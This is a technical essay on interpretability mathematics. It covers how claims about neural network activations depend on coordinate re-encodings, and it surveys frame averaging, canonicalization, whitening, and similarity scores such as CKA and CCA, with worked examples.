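Few properties stay the same under such a wide range of coordinate changes. Near any point, a smooth layer behaves like a matrix, and changes of coordinates on both sides can turn that matrix into any other of the same size and rank. The rank is therefore the only local invariant. If a layer with 512 inputs has rank 22, for example, it uses only a 22-dimensional summary of them. Over larger regions, topology is also preserved, such as whether the inputs that produce a given output form a line or a circle. The essay estimates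 that low-dimensional summaries would provide a bit less than half of what interpretability needs, then looks for ways to restrict the permitted maps.

Yao and colleagues argue that researchers should state the symmetry group as part of any claim. They think the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space, is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations count as the same. A complete claim names the group, the kind of object under study, the procedure that produces the object, and the property claimed for it. The procedure must be equivariant under the group, and the property must be invariant under it. The group must also include every re-encoding that the architecture allows at the site being studied. Otherwise, the claim could be true of one set of weights and false of another that computes the same function.

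On this view, an analyst may choose a larger group than the architecture requires, which makes a claim stronger but leaves fewer properties to make claims about. A cosine of 0.6 between two residual-stream activations is an acceptable property of the model because rotations and an overall scale preserve it, but the same cosine between two keys is not, even with rotary positions. An analyst who studies keys without rotary positions therefore has to assume that all of GL(d) counts as equivalent, while this assumption is optional for one who studies the residual stream.

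One objection is that training produces one particular set of weights, whose geometry is a fact about the network we have. Yao and colleagues accept this, but reply that the fact concerns those weights and the training that produced them. Anyone who wants to generalize from it has to show that it is stable across training runs. I think that's right, and McCann's comparison across seeds is the kind of evidence needed, whether or not one accepts the Haar claim.

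Another reply is that encodings with the same function may still differ in ways that matter. The neuron axes after a ReLU are one example. Another is weight decay, which penalizes the sum of squared weights during training. Godfrey and colleagues acknowledge that it reduces the scaling symmetry their theory describes. Suppose a ReLU neuron's incoming weights (including its bias) have length 4 and its outgoing weights have length 1. Halving the incoming weights and doubling the outgoing ones makes both lengths 2 and lowers the penalty from 17 to 8, the minimum over all rescalings of the neuron. Weight decay therefore favors one scale for each neuron that has nonzero weights on both sides.

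Between two matrices V and W, the penalty after re-encoding by D is

|DV|² + |WD⁻¹|² = tr(PVVᵀ) + tr(P⁻¹WᵀW), where P = DᵀD.

If V and W both have rank d, exactly one P minimizes this expression, and P determines D up to a rotation. Weight decay thus reduces the symmetry group from GL(d) to a copy of O(d), at least for a network that fully minimizes its loss plus the penalty. Real training stops before reaching that minimum, and the popular optimizer AdamW doesn't exactly minimize this sum.

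Noise has a similar effect. If every neuron carries independent noise of the same size, re-encoding by D changes how much noise reaches the output, unless D is a rotation. With next-layer weights (1, 3) and noise of variance 1, the output noise has variance 10. Shrinking the first neuron's activation tenfold requires weights of (10, 3) to compensate, which raises the variance to 109. The second encoding is therefore much less reliable, although both give the same outputs when there is no noise.

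These differences don't matter to a claim about the function alone. But for a claim about how a network computes that function under noise or weight decay, rotations may be the only re-encodings that count as equivalent, and the average over rotations exists.

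## Frames, canonical forms and weighted averages for non-compact groups

The weights can absorb more than rotations at sites such as queries, keys and neurons after a ReLU. At these sites, averaging over any fixed distribution of re-encodings gives an answer that depends on the starting encoding. One way to avoid this is to choose the re-encodings separately for each encoding, using a rule under which transforming the encoding transforms the chosen re-encodings correspondingly.

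Puny, Atzmon and colleagues (2021), in *Frame Averaging for Invariant and Equivariant Network Design*, call such a rule a frame. A frame F assigns to each encoding E a nonempty set F(E) of group members, and it satisfies

F(hE) = hF(E) for every group member h,

where hF(E) is the set of products hg with g in F(E). If these sets are finite, the frame average of a description q is

q̄(E) = (1/|F(E)|) Σ q(g⁻¹E), with one term for each g in F(E).

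The inverse appears because each g in F(E) records how E differs from some standard encoding, and g⁻¹ undoes the difference. To check that q̄ is invariant, re-encode E by h. The members of F(hE) are the products hg with g in F(E), so there are equally many of them, and

q((hg)⁻¹hE) = q(g⁻¹h⁻¹hE) = q(g⁻¹E).

The sum therefore has the same terms as before.

A frame average can work for a non-compact group because it averages over a finite set with equal weights and so, unlike the Haar average, needs no invariant measure on the whole group. Puny and colleagues give the example of adding the same constant to every entry of a list. The frame contains one group member, the shift by the list's mean, and the frame average subtracts that mean before applying q.

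Positive scalings of neurons also have a one-element frame. Let F(H) contain only the diagonal matrix whose entries are each neuron's largest absolute activation over the n inputs. Rescaling a neuron multiplies its entry by the same factor, so the frame condition holds as long as no neuron is zero on all n inputs. In the running example, u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1), so both entries are 1 and the cosine similarity stays at 0. Doubling neuron 1 changes the activations to (2, 1) and (2, −1), whose cosine similarity is 0.6. The frame divides the first coordinate by 2, which recovers u and v and returns the cosine similarity to 0.

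For a direction, the frame average is the mean of g q(g⁻¹E) over the frame's members g. For a probe, the inverse transpose of g replaces the outer g. Puny and colleagues prove that frame averaging preserves expressive power up to a constant factor. If a function comes within ε of an equivariant target on the inputs g⁻¹E, its frame average comes within Cε of that target on the original inputs, where C is the largest factor by which any frame member in use stretches an output. C is 1 for rotations, but it can be large for a non-compact group and is finite only if the frame's members stay bounded over the inputs of interest.

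### Stabilizers and canonical forms

A frame can't be smaller than the stabilizer. If s leaves E unchanged, then F(E) = F(sE) = sF(E), so whenever F(E) contains g it also contains sg. A finite frame is therefore possible only where stabilizers are finite. Under GL(2), the stabilizer of the single activation u is infinite, so u has no finite frame. A matrix H of rank d has a trivial stabilizer, but reaching rank d needs at least d inputs, or thousands for a layer of a large language model. A single dead neuron makes the stabilizer infinite, because rescaling that neuron leaves the activations unchanged.

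Kaba and colleagues proposed a closely related method in 2023, which Panigrahi and Mondal restate in *Improved Canonicalization for Model Agnostic Equivariance* (2024). A function c chooses one group member for each input x, with c(hx) = hc(x) for every group member h, and the analyst works with c(x)⁻¹x instead of x. This is a frame with one element, so it fails for inputs with a nontrivial stabilizer. Kaba and colleagues handle those inputs by relaxing the equivariance requirement.

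Ma, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *A Canonicalization Perspective on Invariant and Equivariant Learning*, avoid the problem by choosing inputs instead of group members. Their canonicalization assigns to E a set C(E) with C(hE) = C(E). When C(E) lies in the orbit of E, they call it an orbit canonicalization, and the average of q over C(E) is invariant. Every frame gives one, namely the set of all g⁻¹E with g in F(E), and every orbit canonicalization comes from a frame in this way. Where the sets are finite, their sizes satisfy

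|C(E)| = |F(E)| / |stabilizer of E|.

Suppose an analyst sorts neurons by mean activation to remove the dependence on neuron order. If 20 neurons are dead and no other means tie, the frame contains 20! permutations, one for each way of ordering the dead neurons. They all produce the same sorted matrix, so the canonicalization has one element. Ma and colleagues' result means that describing this one matrix gives exactly the frame average.

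A canonical form can exist even when the stabilizer is infinite. For example, under GL(2) we can send any nonzero activation u to (1, 0). But the canonical form alone is enough only for invariant descriptions. Suppose the description of (1, 0) is the direction (0, 1), and we want to carry it back to u. We can use any invertible g that sends (1, 0) to u. Depending on g, (0, 1) can go to any vector that isn't a multiple of u, so the direction in the original coordinates is undetermined.

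### Minimal frames

Lin, Helwig and colleagues (2024), in *Equivariance via Minimal Frame Averaging for More Symmetries and Efficiency*, define a minimal frame as one whose set at each input has no proper subset that another frame could use there. They construct it from a canonical form, which chooses a representative E₀ of each input's orbit. The minimal frame at an input E consists of all the group elements that carry E₀ to E. If h is one such element, these are the products hs, with s in the stabilizer of E₀.

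Their paper covers several non-compact groups: translations, the Euclidean group of rotations, reflections and translations, the Lorentz group of special relativity, GL(d) and SL(d). For GL(d), the rule picks d inputs whose activations are linearly independent and puts them in the columns of an invertible matrix A. Re-encoding by D changes A to DA and doesn't affect which activations are linearly independent, so F(H) = {A} is a frame. The frame average evaluates the description on A⁻¹H, which uses the chosen activations as coordinate axes.

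The result is exactly invariant, but it depends on which inputs the rule picks. Add a third input to the running example, with activation w = (3, 1) = 2u + v. There are three ways to choose two of the three inputs:

| Inputs chosen as axes | New coordinates of u | New coordinates of v | Cosine of u and v |
|---|---|---|---|
| u and v | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |
| u and w | (1, 0) | (−2, 1) | −0.89 |
| v and w | (−1/2, 1/2) | (1, 0) | −0.71 |

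Each row gives the same cosine in every encoding, so all three are invariant descriptions of the same activations. A frame containing all three matrices gives their mean, −0.53, which is invariant too. (Whitening gives another frame for GL(d), one that treats all the inputs alike.)

Lin and colleagues note that the GL(d) frame needs a bound on the determinant of A to keep the inverse stable. If the chosen activations are (1, 1) and (1, 1.001), the determinant is 0.001 and the entries of A⁻¹ are about 1,000 in size. An error of 0.01 in one coordinate of a third activation then becomes an error of about 10 in each new coordinate.

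Their formula for SL(d) also needs a small correction. It divides A by the d-th root of the absolute value of its determinant and multiplies the result by the determinant's sign. When d is even, negating a matrix doesn't change its determinant, so a matrix with a negative determinant ends up with determinant −1 instead of 1. This happens, for example, to the matrix with columns u and v, whose determinant is −2. Negating one column instead of the whole matrix fixes this.

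In tests on random data, Lin and colleagues found that their frames were equivariant up to rounding error, while frames that rely on sampling had non-negligible errors. Exactness made little difference to accuracy, though. With a Lorentz frame, the accuracy of a network that recognizes top quarks in simulated particle collisions went from 94.2136% to 94.2178%. In a task that predicts the energies of catalysts, replacing a sampled rotation frame with an exact one cut the invariance error from 0.062 to 0.000009 electronvolts, but the prediction error stayed near 0.54. These results suggest that making a description invariant across encodings does not necessarily make it more accurate.

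### Minimizing an energy over an orbit

Kaba and colleagues also suggested a general way to choose a canonical form by defining an energy J, a function that assigns a number to every input, and taking the member of the orbit with the lowest energy. Panigrahi and Mondal trained a network to compute the energy for the four quarter turns of an image. A fine-tuned classifier averaged 69.7% accuracy over the four orientations of the CIFAR-10 test images without this network and 97.2% with it. The minimization is easy for a group with four members, since one can compute all four energies and compare them.

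When the group is non-compact, the energy may have no minimum on an orbit. *Lie Algebra Canonicalization* (Shumaylov, Zaika et al., 2024) gives the example of positive scalings of the plane, with energy J(x) = |x|². The orbit of a nonzero vector u is the ray of all positive multiples of u. As u is scaled towards the origin, its energy approaches 0, but only the origin has energy 0. The origin is a limit of points on the ray but isn't on the ray itself, so the orbit isn't closed and the energy has no minimum on it.

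Activation matrices under GL(d) have the same problem. The orbit of any nonzero H contains H/2, H/4 and so on, which approach the zero matrix without reaching it, so minimizing the size of the activations never produces a canonical encoding. Other energies fail because their minimizing sequences diverge. For example, 1/(1 + |x|²) keeps decreasing as |x| grows.

To rule out the escape to infinity, Shumaylov and colleagues require the energy to be coercive, meaning that it exceeds any given bound outside some compact set. They minimize over the orbit's closure, which adds any limit points the orbit is missing. If the energy is also lower semicontinuous, meaning that it can't jump upwards in the limit, the closure always contains a minimizer. Equivalent inputs have the same closure, so the result is invariant.

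Canonicalizing on orbit closures can lose a great deal of information. Every ray in the plane has the origin as a limit point, so if the energy is |x|², the canonical form of every activation is the origin and every description becomes a constant. Shumaylov and colleagues prove that limits of weighted orbit canonicalizations are always canonicalizations on closures, and such a limit can lose information that every map in the sequence preserves. For example, sending x to the point on its ray at distance 1/k from the origin preserves the direction of x for every k, but the limit as k grows sends every x to 0.

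A better energy is J(x) = |x|² + 1/|x|², taken as infinite at 0, which has exactly one minimizer on each ray from the origin, at length 1. The closure is then unnecessary, and the canonical form keeps the direction.

Some energies have infinitely many minimizers on an orbit. For example, the minimizers of J(H) = |H|² − ln det(HHᵀ) are the encodings with HHᵀ equal to the identity. Shumaylov and colleagues therefore introduce weighted canonicalizations, which assign each input a probability distribution over inputs and give equivalent inputs the same distribution. They spread the probability evenly over the minimizers using Hausdorff measure, a generalization of area, and assume that the set of minimizers has nonzero measure.

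Shumaylov and colleagues acknowledge that there is no unique way to choose the energy. They aim for low energy to mean high likelihood under the downstream model's training data, so that the canonical form resembles inputs the model has seen. This addresses Zhou and colleagues' objection about inputs far from the training data. An analyst with an automated neuron labeller could likewise choose an energy that favours the activations' natural scale. But such an energy gives one range of encodings a special status, which the original argument for averaging was meant to avoid.

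Shumaylov and colleagues tested their method, LieLAC, on images of handwritten digits. They applied a convolutional classifier trained on the ordinary MNIST digits to affNIST, in which affine maps (a linear map plus a shift) distort the digits. For the energy, they used a neural network that estimates likelihood, together with a learned penalty.

| Method | Accuracy on MNIST | Accuracy on affNIST |
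|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 0.985 | 0.629 |
| Classifier with LieLAC | 0.979 | 0.972 |
| affConv, a network with affine symmetry built in | 0.982 | 0.943 |

LieLAC recovered nearly all the accuracy lost to distortion but reduced accuracy on the undistorted digits by 0.006. The minimization is non-convex even when the energy is convex, so LieLAC ran gradient descent from several starting points. If the search stops at a local minimum, two equivalent images can get different canonical forms, and invariance is no longer guaranteed. The gap between 0.979 and 0.972 is probably due partly to this and partly to pixels lost in the distortion. The test provides little evidence about transformations far from the identity, because the digits must stay legible for accuracy to be meaningful.

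### Weighting by a cutoff

An average over infinitely many re-encodings is still possible if the weights change with the encoding. Dym and colleagues introduced weighted frames, which assign to each encoding E a probability distribution over the group. Sampling from the distribution for hE is equivalent to sampling g from the distribution for E and taking hg. The average of q(g⁻¹E) under the distribution for E is therefore invariant, because (hg)⁻¹hE = g⁻¹E as before.

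The infinite Haar measure μ provides a way to build weighted frames. Choose a nonnegative function c on encodings, called a cutoff, and give each group member g a weight proportional to c(g⁻¹E):

q̄(E) = ∫ q(g⁻¹E) c(g⁻¹E) dμ(g) / ∫ c(g⁻¹E) dμ(g).

If we replace E by hE and write g = hk, then g⁻¹hE = k⁻¹E, and μ gives the same measure to a set of k as to the corresponding set of g. The numerator and denominator therefore don't change, so q̄(hE) = q̄(E). The average is well defined even though the total measure of μ is infinite, because c reduces the weight of distant re-encodings and the denominator normalizes the remaining weight.

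The denominator has to be positive and finite. It is finite if the group action is proper and c is continuous and vanishes outside a compact set, because then only a compact set of g contributes to the integral. An action is proper if, for every compact set K of encodings, the group members that move some point of K to a point of K form a compact set. Under the same conditions, the denominator is positive if c is positive somewhere on the orbit of E.

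GL(d) acts properly on matrices H of rank d. To see this, suppose all the singular values of H and DH lie between 1/r and r. Since H has rank d, it has a right inverse H⁺ that stretches no vector by more than a factor of r, so D = (DH)H⁺ stretches no vector by more than r². Exchanging the roles of H and DH gives the same bound for D⁻¹. The matrices D that satisfy both bounds form a compact set. Each orbit contains a matrix whose singular values all equal 1, so a single cutoff that is positive near such matrices can be used for every H of rank d.

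The construction fails when H has lower rank. If a neuron is dead, rescaling it leaves c(g⁻¹E) unchanged, so the weights do not decrease in that direction and the denominator is infinite or zero. No other weighted frame works either, because every member of the stabilizer would have to leave the distribution for E unchanged, and only a compact group can do this to a probability distribution on GL(d). Shumaylov and colleagues therefore relax the condition for non-compact stabilizers by ignoring differences between group members that produce the same g⁻¹E, which is enough for invariant descriptions.

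### An example with one neuron

Take a single neuron with a positive activation x and the group of positive scalings, whose Haar measure is dt/t. The description is "is the activation above 1?", with value 1 for yes and 0 for no. Choose a reference scale a > 0 and the cutoff

c(y) = (y/a) exp(−y/a).

This cutoff doesn't vanish outside a compact set, but it falls off fast enough in both directions. Write y = x/t for the re-encoded activation. As t runs over the positive numbers so does y, and the Haar measure becomes dy/y. The denominator is

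∫ (y/a) exp(−y/a) dy/y = ∫ (1/a) exp(−y/a) dy = 1,

with both integrals from 0 to infinity, so the weights are already normalized. They give y an exponential distribution with mean a, whatever x was. The average description is the probability that y exceeds 1:

q̄ = ∫ (1/a) exp(−y/a) dy from 1 to infinity = exp(−1/a).

For a = 1 this is 0.37, and for a = 10 it is 0.90. Both values are exactly invariant, and a suitable choice of a gives any number strictly between 0 and 1. None of these values carries information about x, because a scaling can turn any positive activation into any other.

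With two inputs, the average can be informative, depending on the cutoff. Suppose the neuron's activations are 1 and 2, and the question is whether the second is above 1. If the cutoff depends on the first activation, the second re-encoded activation is 2y, and the average is exp(−1/(2a)), or 0.61 for a = 1. For general activations, the 2 in this formula is replaced by the ratio of the second activation to the first. Rescaling preserves this ratio, so the average gives information about the neuron. If the cutoff depends on the second activation instead, the average is again exp(−1/a), which doesn't depend on the ratio.

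In GL(d), a suitable cutoff can repair the average over Gaussian matrices, which earlier gave 0 and 0.50 for two equivalent encodings of u and v. Let

c(H) = det(HHᵀ)^(d/2) exp(−|H|²/2).

The determinant cancels the denominator of the Haar measure, dX/|det X|^d, leaving a Gaussian distribution. The weighted average first re-encodes the activations so that HHᵀ is the identity and then applies a matrix with independent standard normal entries. Both encodings of u and v now give an average cosine of 0.

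### Too many invariant averages

The same recipe turns any probability distribution over GL(d) into an invariant average. If the stabilizers are trivial, we can assign any distribution ν to one encoding E₀ in an orbit. The frame condition then determines the distribution for every other encoding hE₀ in the orbit, which must be ν multiplied by h. A single orbit therefore has as many weighted frames as there are probability distributions on the group. If ν puts all its weight on one group element, the average is the value of q at one encoding, so a frame average can equal any value that q takes on the orbit. For the cosine of two linearly independent activations, that means any number strictly between −1 and 1.

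There are many invariant averages, but each gives some encodings in the orbit more weight than others, because equal weighting would require a uniform distribution on GL(d), which does not exist. Equal weighting would have singled out one average, and without it the group structure provides no basis for choosing among them.

This abundance is consistent with the proof that GL(d) has no invariant mean, because that proof concerned a single averaging rule for all encodings, under which reversing y reverses the average cosine of x and y. With a frame, reversing y also changes the distribution, so the average cosine need not reverse. For example, the frame that sends the first activation to (1, 0) and the second to (1, 1) gives a cosine of 0.71 for x and y, and also for x and −y when that pair is analysed separately. Analysing x, y and −y together with one frame gives the two pairs opposite cosines,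 but the cosine of two inputs can then depend on the other inputs in the dataset, as it did when w was added to u and v.

An analyst who uses a frame should therefore report it with the result. Computing the description with two quite different frames also helps. If q is invariant, every frame returns q itself, so different results prove that q depends on the encoding. Matching results are weaker evidence that q is invariant, since they can occur by chance.

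One can also avoid averaging by building the symmetry into a network. Kim, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Equivariant Neural Networks for General Linear Symmetries on Lie Algebras*, do this for n-by-n matrices that GL(n) transforms by conjugation, X → gXg⁻¹. Non-compactness is an obstacle for them too, because no inner product on these matrices is invariant under conjugation. They use the expression

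B(X, Y) = 2n tr(XY) − tr(X) tr(Y),

which is invariant because conjugation preserves traces. It isn't an inner product, since B(X, X) is 0 for the nonzero matrix with rows (0, 1) and (0, 0), but it is enough to build nonlinear layers that are exactly equivariant.

Their networks need no frame, cutoff or energy. However, activations transform by left multiplication, H → DH, whereas conjugation applies to maps from a layer's activation space to itself, such as the recurrent weights of a recurrent network. The symmetry must also be built into the network from the start, but a frame can be added to an existing interpretability method without retraining it.

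## Whitening and the rotation that remains

When a frame uses d inputs as coordinate axes, the result depends on which inputs the analyst picks. Whitening uses all n inputs. It re-encodes the activations so that their second-moment matrix is the identity, which gives every direction the same total squared activation.

Let S = HHᵀ, so that entry (i, j) of S is the product of the activations of neurons i and j, summed over the inputs. Dividing S by n would change only the overall scale. Suppose the d rows of H are linearly independent. Then S is positive definite and has a unique positive definite inverse square root, S^(−1/2). The whitened activations are Z = S^(−1/2)H, and ZZᵀ = S^(−1/2)SS^(−1/2) = I.

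Now re-encode H by any invertible matrix D. The matrix S becomes S′ = DSDᵀ, and the whitened activations become

Z′ = S′^(−1/2)DH = (S′^(−1/2)DS^(1/2))Z = QZ.

The matrix Q in brackets is a rotation, because

QQᵀ = S′^(−1/2)DSDᵀS′^(−1/2) = I.

Whitening therefore removes all of GL(d) except a rotation. Braithwaite, Borgi and colleagues prove the same theorem in *Heterogeneous Sheaf Neural Networks*, using the polar decomposition of DS^(1/2). They needed it for networks on graphs in which every node has its own arbitrary coordinates.

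The running example shows this if we add a third input with activation e₁ = (1, 0) to u = (1, 1) and v = (1, −1). Then S = diag(3, 2), and whitening divides the first coordinate by √3 and the second by √2. The whitened u and v have inner product 1/3 − 1/2 = −1/6 and squared length 1/3 + 1/2 = 5/6, so their cosine is −0.2. Re-encoding by D = diag(2, 1) changes S to diag(12, 2). Whitening now divides the first coordinate by √12 instead of √3, which cancels the doubling, so the cosine is still −0.2.

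In that case Q is the identity. The shear with rows (1, 1) and (0, 1) gives a different Q. The whitened u moves from (0.58, 0.71) to (0.82, 0.41), and the whitened v from (0.58, −0.71) to (0.24, −0.88). Both turn clockwise by about 24 degrees, so the cosine between them is still −0.2.

### Whitening as a minimum

Whitening also minimizes the energy |H|² − ln det(HHᵀ) over the orbit. For the encoding DH, this energy is

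J(D) = tr(DSDᵀ) − ln det(DSDᵀ).

Let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of DSDᵀ. Then J is the sum of the terms λ_i − ln λ_i. Each term grows without limit as λ_i approaches 0 or infinity, and its derivative, 1 − 1/λ_i, is zero only at λ_i = 1. J therefore reaches its minimum, d, exactly when DSDᵀ = I.

This condition says that DS^(1/2) is a rotation, so the minimizers are the matrices D = RS^(−1/2) with R in O(d). Their inverses form the frame

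F(H) = {S^(1/2)R : R in O(d)}.

The theorem above implies the frame condition. Since DS^(1/2) = S′^(1/2)Q, multiplying every member of F(H) by D gives the matrices S′^(1/2)QR, which together form F(DH).

The frame is infinite, but it is a copy of a compact group, so we can average over it with the Haar probability measure λ on O(d):

q̄(H) = ∫ q(RS^(−1/2)H) dλ(R).

Re-encoding by D changes S^(−1/2)H to QS^(−1/2)H, where Q is orthogonal. The average stays the same because λ is translation invariant. If the description q also uses the next layer's weights W, they are replaced by WS^(1/2)Rᵀ. An analyst can compute this average instead of the one over GL(d), which is impossible.

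### Dependence on the dataset

With only u and v as inputs, H is a square invertible matrix, and the whitened activations have inner products

ZᵀZ = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹H = I.

The whitened cosine is therefore 0, as it is for any two linearly independent activations in a two-neuron layer. Adding e₁ changed it to −0.2. If e₁ occurs m times in the dataset, S becomes diag(m + 2, 2), and the cosine of u and v is −m/(m + 4), which approaches −1 as m grows.

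| Dataset | Whitened cosine of u and v |
|---|---|
| u, v | 0 |
| u, v, e₁ | −0.20 |
| u, v, ten copies of e₁ | −0.71 |
| u, v, w = (3, 1) | −0.63 |

Every value in the table is the same in all encodings. The last row uses the same three inputs as the earlier frames that used two activations as axes. The mean over those frames was −0.53, so treating the inputs alike doesn't give a unique answer either.

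For a large random sample of inputs, S/n approaches the second moment of the distribution they come from, so the result depends on that distribution rather than on individual inputs. An analyst can accept this if the distribution is part of the question, such as how a model represents two sentences relative to ordinary web text. But the same two sentences may have a different cosine relative to computer code.

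### The row space

The inner products of the whitened activations form the n-by-n matrix

P = HᵀS⁻¹H,

which doesn't change when D re-encodes H. It is symmetric and satisfies P² = P and HP = H, so it is the orthogonal projection onto the row space of H. The row space consists of the signals y = wᵀH, where w is any probe. These are exactly the functions of the n inputs that a linear probe can read out without error.

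An invariant description of H can contain no more information than the row space of H. If H and H′ both have rank d and the same row space, then each row of H′ is a weighted sum of the rows of H, so H′ = DH for some matrix D. D must be invertible because both ranks are d. Multiplying H by an invertible matrix doesn't change an invariant description, so H and H′ have the same description. If the description may also use W, the only additional invariant is the product WH that the next layer computes.

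In the example with u, v and e₁, the row space contains the signals with y₁ + y₂ = 2y₃. The next layer's weights (1, 3) give the outputs 4, −2 and 1, which satisfy this equation. No probe can output 1 on the third input and 0 on the others, because those values don't satisfy it. The least-squares fit to that target outputs 1/3 on all three inputs.

If an analyst raises the target value for u by 1 and refits a linear probe by least squares, the probe's output for v changes by the entry of P for u and v, here −1/6. The whitened cosine therefore measures how strongly a label on one input affects the probe's prediction on another, relative to each label's effect on the prediction for its own input.

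This gives the whitened cosine a clear meaning, but the row space does not reflect how large a signal is. A signal that accounts for most of the activations' variance and one that accounts for a millionth of it both count as readable, even though reading the smaller one requires much larger probe weights.

### When the layer is as wide as the dataset

Kornblith and colleagues' theorem about similarity scores follows from this description of the orbits. Let H and H′ be d-by-n activation matrices of rank n, which requires d ≥ n. If a similarity score s satisfies s(DH, K) = s(H, K) for every invertible D and every activation matrix K, then s(H, K) = s(H′, K) for every K.

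Because H and H′ both have rank n, the n columns of each are linearly independent and can be extended to a basis of d-dimensional space. Some invertible D maps the first basis to the second, so DH = H′ and the two scores agree. This holds even if H and H′ come from different networks, or if one of them consists of random numbers.

The theorem matters most for small datasets. It will usually apply to an experiment with 500 prompts and one activation per prompt, in a layer with 4,096 neurons. If the analyst instead records an activation at every position in a long text, n soon exceeds 4,096.

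Whitened cosines don't become informative all at once when n passes d. If all the whitened activations have the same length, the root-mean-square cosine between two different inputs is

√((n − d)/(d(n − 1))).

In a layer with 768 neurons, the typical similarity between inputs after whitening is 0.017 for 1,000 inputs and approaches 0.036 as the number of inputs grows. Whitening fixes these values regardless of what the network has learned, so we can learn about the network only from which pairs of inputs are more or less similar than is typical.

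Kornblith and colleagues also point out that whitening both sets of activations before comparing them makes a rotation-invariant score invariant to all of GL(d). Whitening before computing CKA gives a version of canonical correlation analysis (CCA), an older method that finds the most strongly correlated directions in two datasets. For centered activations of equal width, the mean squared canonical correlation equals the CKA of the whitened activations.

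They compared the two scores on ten convolutional networks that differed only in their random starting weights. For each layer of one network, they found the most similar layer in another and checked whether it was at the same depth. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, while mean squared CCA found it 10.6% of the time, about as often as guessing among ten layers would. The theorem may explain part of this failure, since convolutional layers can have more neurons than there are training images.

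Another reason is that CCA weights all pairs of principal components equally, whereas CKA weights each pair by the product of their variances. CCA therefore gives two networks that agree only in their large components the same score as two that agree only in their small ones. Invariance to GL(d) doesn't always hurt a score's performance this much, however. In transformers, all the scores tested beat chance, and mean squared CCA did slightly better than most.

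### Amplifying weak directions

Cain proposes whitening as a standard choice of coordinates and measures its effect on the network trained on Digits. Before whitening, the eigenvalues of the second-moment matrix ranged from about 0.015 to 36.6. Afterwards, they differed from 1 by about 6 × 10⁻⁶ on average. Whitening makes them equal 1 by construction, so this result confirms only that the arithmetic is correct.

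The original eigenvalue range, from 0.015 to 36.6, is more informative. Whitening divides each principal direction by the square root of its eigenvalue, so it multiplies the weakest direction by about 8.2 and the strongest by about 0.17. The weakest direction therefore grows by a factor of about 49 relative to the strongest. This is more distortion than in Cain's example with condition number 20, where about 37% of the nearest neighbours changed.

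Suppose each coordinate of the activations carries an error of typical size 0.05. This error is less than 1% of the signal along the strongest direction and about 41% along the weakest. Whitening doesn't change these percentages, but it gives the two directions equal weight in every cosine, so a description of the whitened activations may be mostly noise.

The usual remedy is to add a small multiple of the identity before taking the inverse square root:

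Z_ε = (HHᵀ + εI)^(−1/2)H.

Adding εI to HHᵀ limits the amplification to 1/√ε and works even when H doesn't have full row rank, but it gives up exact invariance. After re-encoding by D, the regularized matrix is DHHᵀDᵀ + εI, whereas the proof needs D(HHᵀ + εI)Dᵀ. These are equal only if DDᵀ = I. Braithwaite and colleagues acknowledge that the regularized version only approximates their theorem.

In the example with three inputs and ε = 1, the cosine of u and v is −1/7, or about −0.14. Doubling the first neuron changes it to −1/25, or −0.04. With ε = 0.01, the two values are −0.199 and −0.198, which is close enough for most purposes. But no fixed ε works for all encodings. If an encoding makes the activations a thousand times smaller, even ε = 0.01 is much larger than HHᵀ, and the cosine is close to its unwhitened value of 0.

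Dropping the weakest directions causes a similar problem. SVCCA, a variant of CCA, keeps only enough principal components to explain a fixed share of the variance. Kornblith and colleagues note that SVCCA is invariant to an invertible map only if the map doesn't change which subspace SVCCA keeps.

One could avoid the problem by replacing the identity with a matrix T that transforms in the same way as S, such as the second moment of the same layer's activations on a larger reference dataset. Then S + εT becomes D(S + εT)Dᵀ, and the same proof applies. The drawback is that the answer also depends on the reference dataset.

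### Ways to treat the rotation

The simplest treatment is to average over the rotations that remain after whitening. The averaged description is a function of P, which contains all the invariant information, so a description of similarities between inputs can lose little. Descriptions of single coordinates lose more. The fourth-power score of alignment with the neurons averages to 3/(d + 2) for every input, with or without whitening, and labels for individual neurons become labels for random directions.

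Braithwaite and colleagues instead choose a single rotation, the R that minimizes |RZ − A|², where A is a reference matrix with the same shape as Z. R is unique if ZAᵀ is invertible. Replacing Z by QZ replaces R by RQᵀ, so the aligned activations RZ don't change. Their network learns A during training. An analyst comparing two networks could set A to the second network's whitened activations on the same inputs. For a single network there is no obvious choice of A, and the coordinates of RZ depend on that choice.

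They used the method to combine the activations of all the nodes in a graph into one description of the graph. On a dataset of enzymes, the F1 score, averaged over the classes, rose from 19.9 with simple averaging to 62.4. On a dataset of small molecules, it rose only from 94.9 to 98.7. The method also includes learned attention weights and an extra trained layer, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain comes from whitening and alignment.

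#### Independent components

The second moment of whitened activations is the same in every direction, so it can't single out a rotation. Higher moments can, unless the activations are Gaussian. Independent component analysis (ICA) exploits this. Suppose the activations are centered and scaled to variance 1 in every direction, and that they are a rotated copy of d independent signals. The excess kurtosis of a signal with mean 0 and variance 1 is its mean fourth power minus 3, which is zero for a Gaussian. Let κ_i be the excess kurtosis of signal i. If we project the activations onto a unit vector with components b_i along the directions of the signals, the projection has excess kurtosis

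Σ b_i⁴κ_i.

Suppose each signal is 0 in 90% of cases and ±√10 otherwise, with both signs equally likely. Its mean fourth power is 10, so κ_i = 7. In two dimensions, the projection at angle θ from the first signal has excess kurtosis 7(cos⁴θ + sin⁴θ), which is 7 along either signal and 3.5 halfway between them. This is the same fourth-power score as before. Averaging it over rotations gave a constant, but its maxima identify the two signal directions.

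The maxima don't determine the order of the signals or their signs. The remaining symmetries form the group of signed permutations, which has 2^d·d! members, or eight for d = 2. Because this group is finite, an exact average over it exists.

ICA also reduces the dependence on the dataset. If a second dataset changes how strongly each signal varies but leaves the signals independent and non-Gaussian, the whitening matrix changes but the recovered directions in the original activation space stay the same. This advantage depends on the layer mixing at most d independent signals. If it doesn't, the kurtosis may still have well-defined maxima that transform correctly when the encoding changes, but they may not correspond to anything the network uses.

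#### Gradients

Another way to fix the rotation is to look at how later layers use the activations. Let g be the gradient of some later quantity with respect to the activation vector, and let G be the average of ggᵀ over the inputs. If there are several later quantities, G sums their contributions. Re-encoding by D multiplies gradients by the inverse transpose of D, so G becomes D⁻ᵀGD⁻¹, while S becomes DSDᵀ. The product SG therefore becomes D(SG)D⁻¹, which has the same eigenvalues as SG.

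In whitened coordinates, the second moment of the gradients is S^(1/2)GS^(1/2), which has the same eigenvalues as SG. If the eigenvalues are all different, the eigenvectors give d perpendicular directions, each determined up to sign. Nearly equal eigenvalues make these directions unstable. An eigenvalue is large when the activations vary along its direction and later layers are sensitive to that variation.

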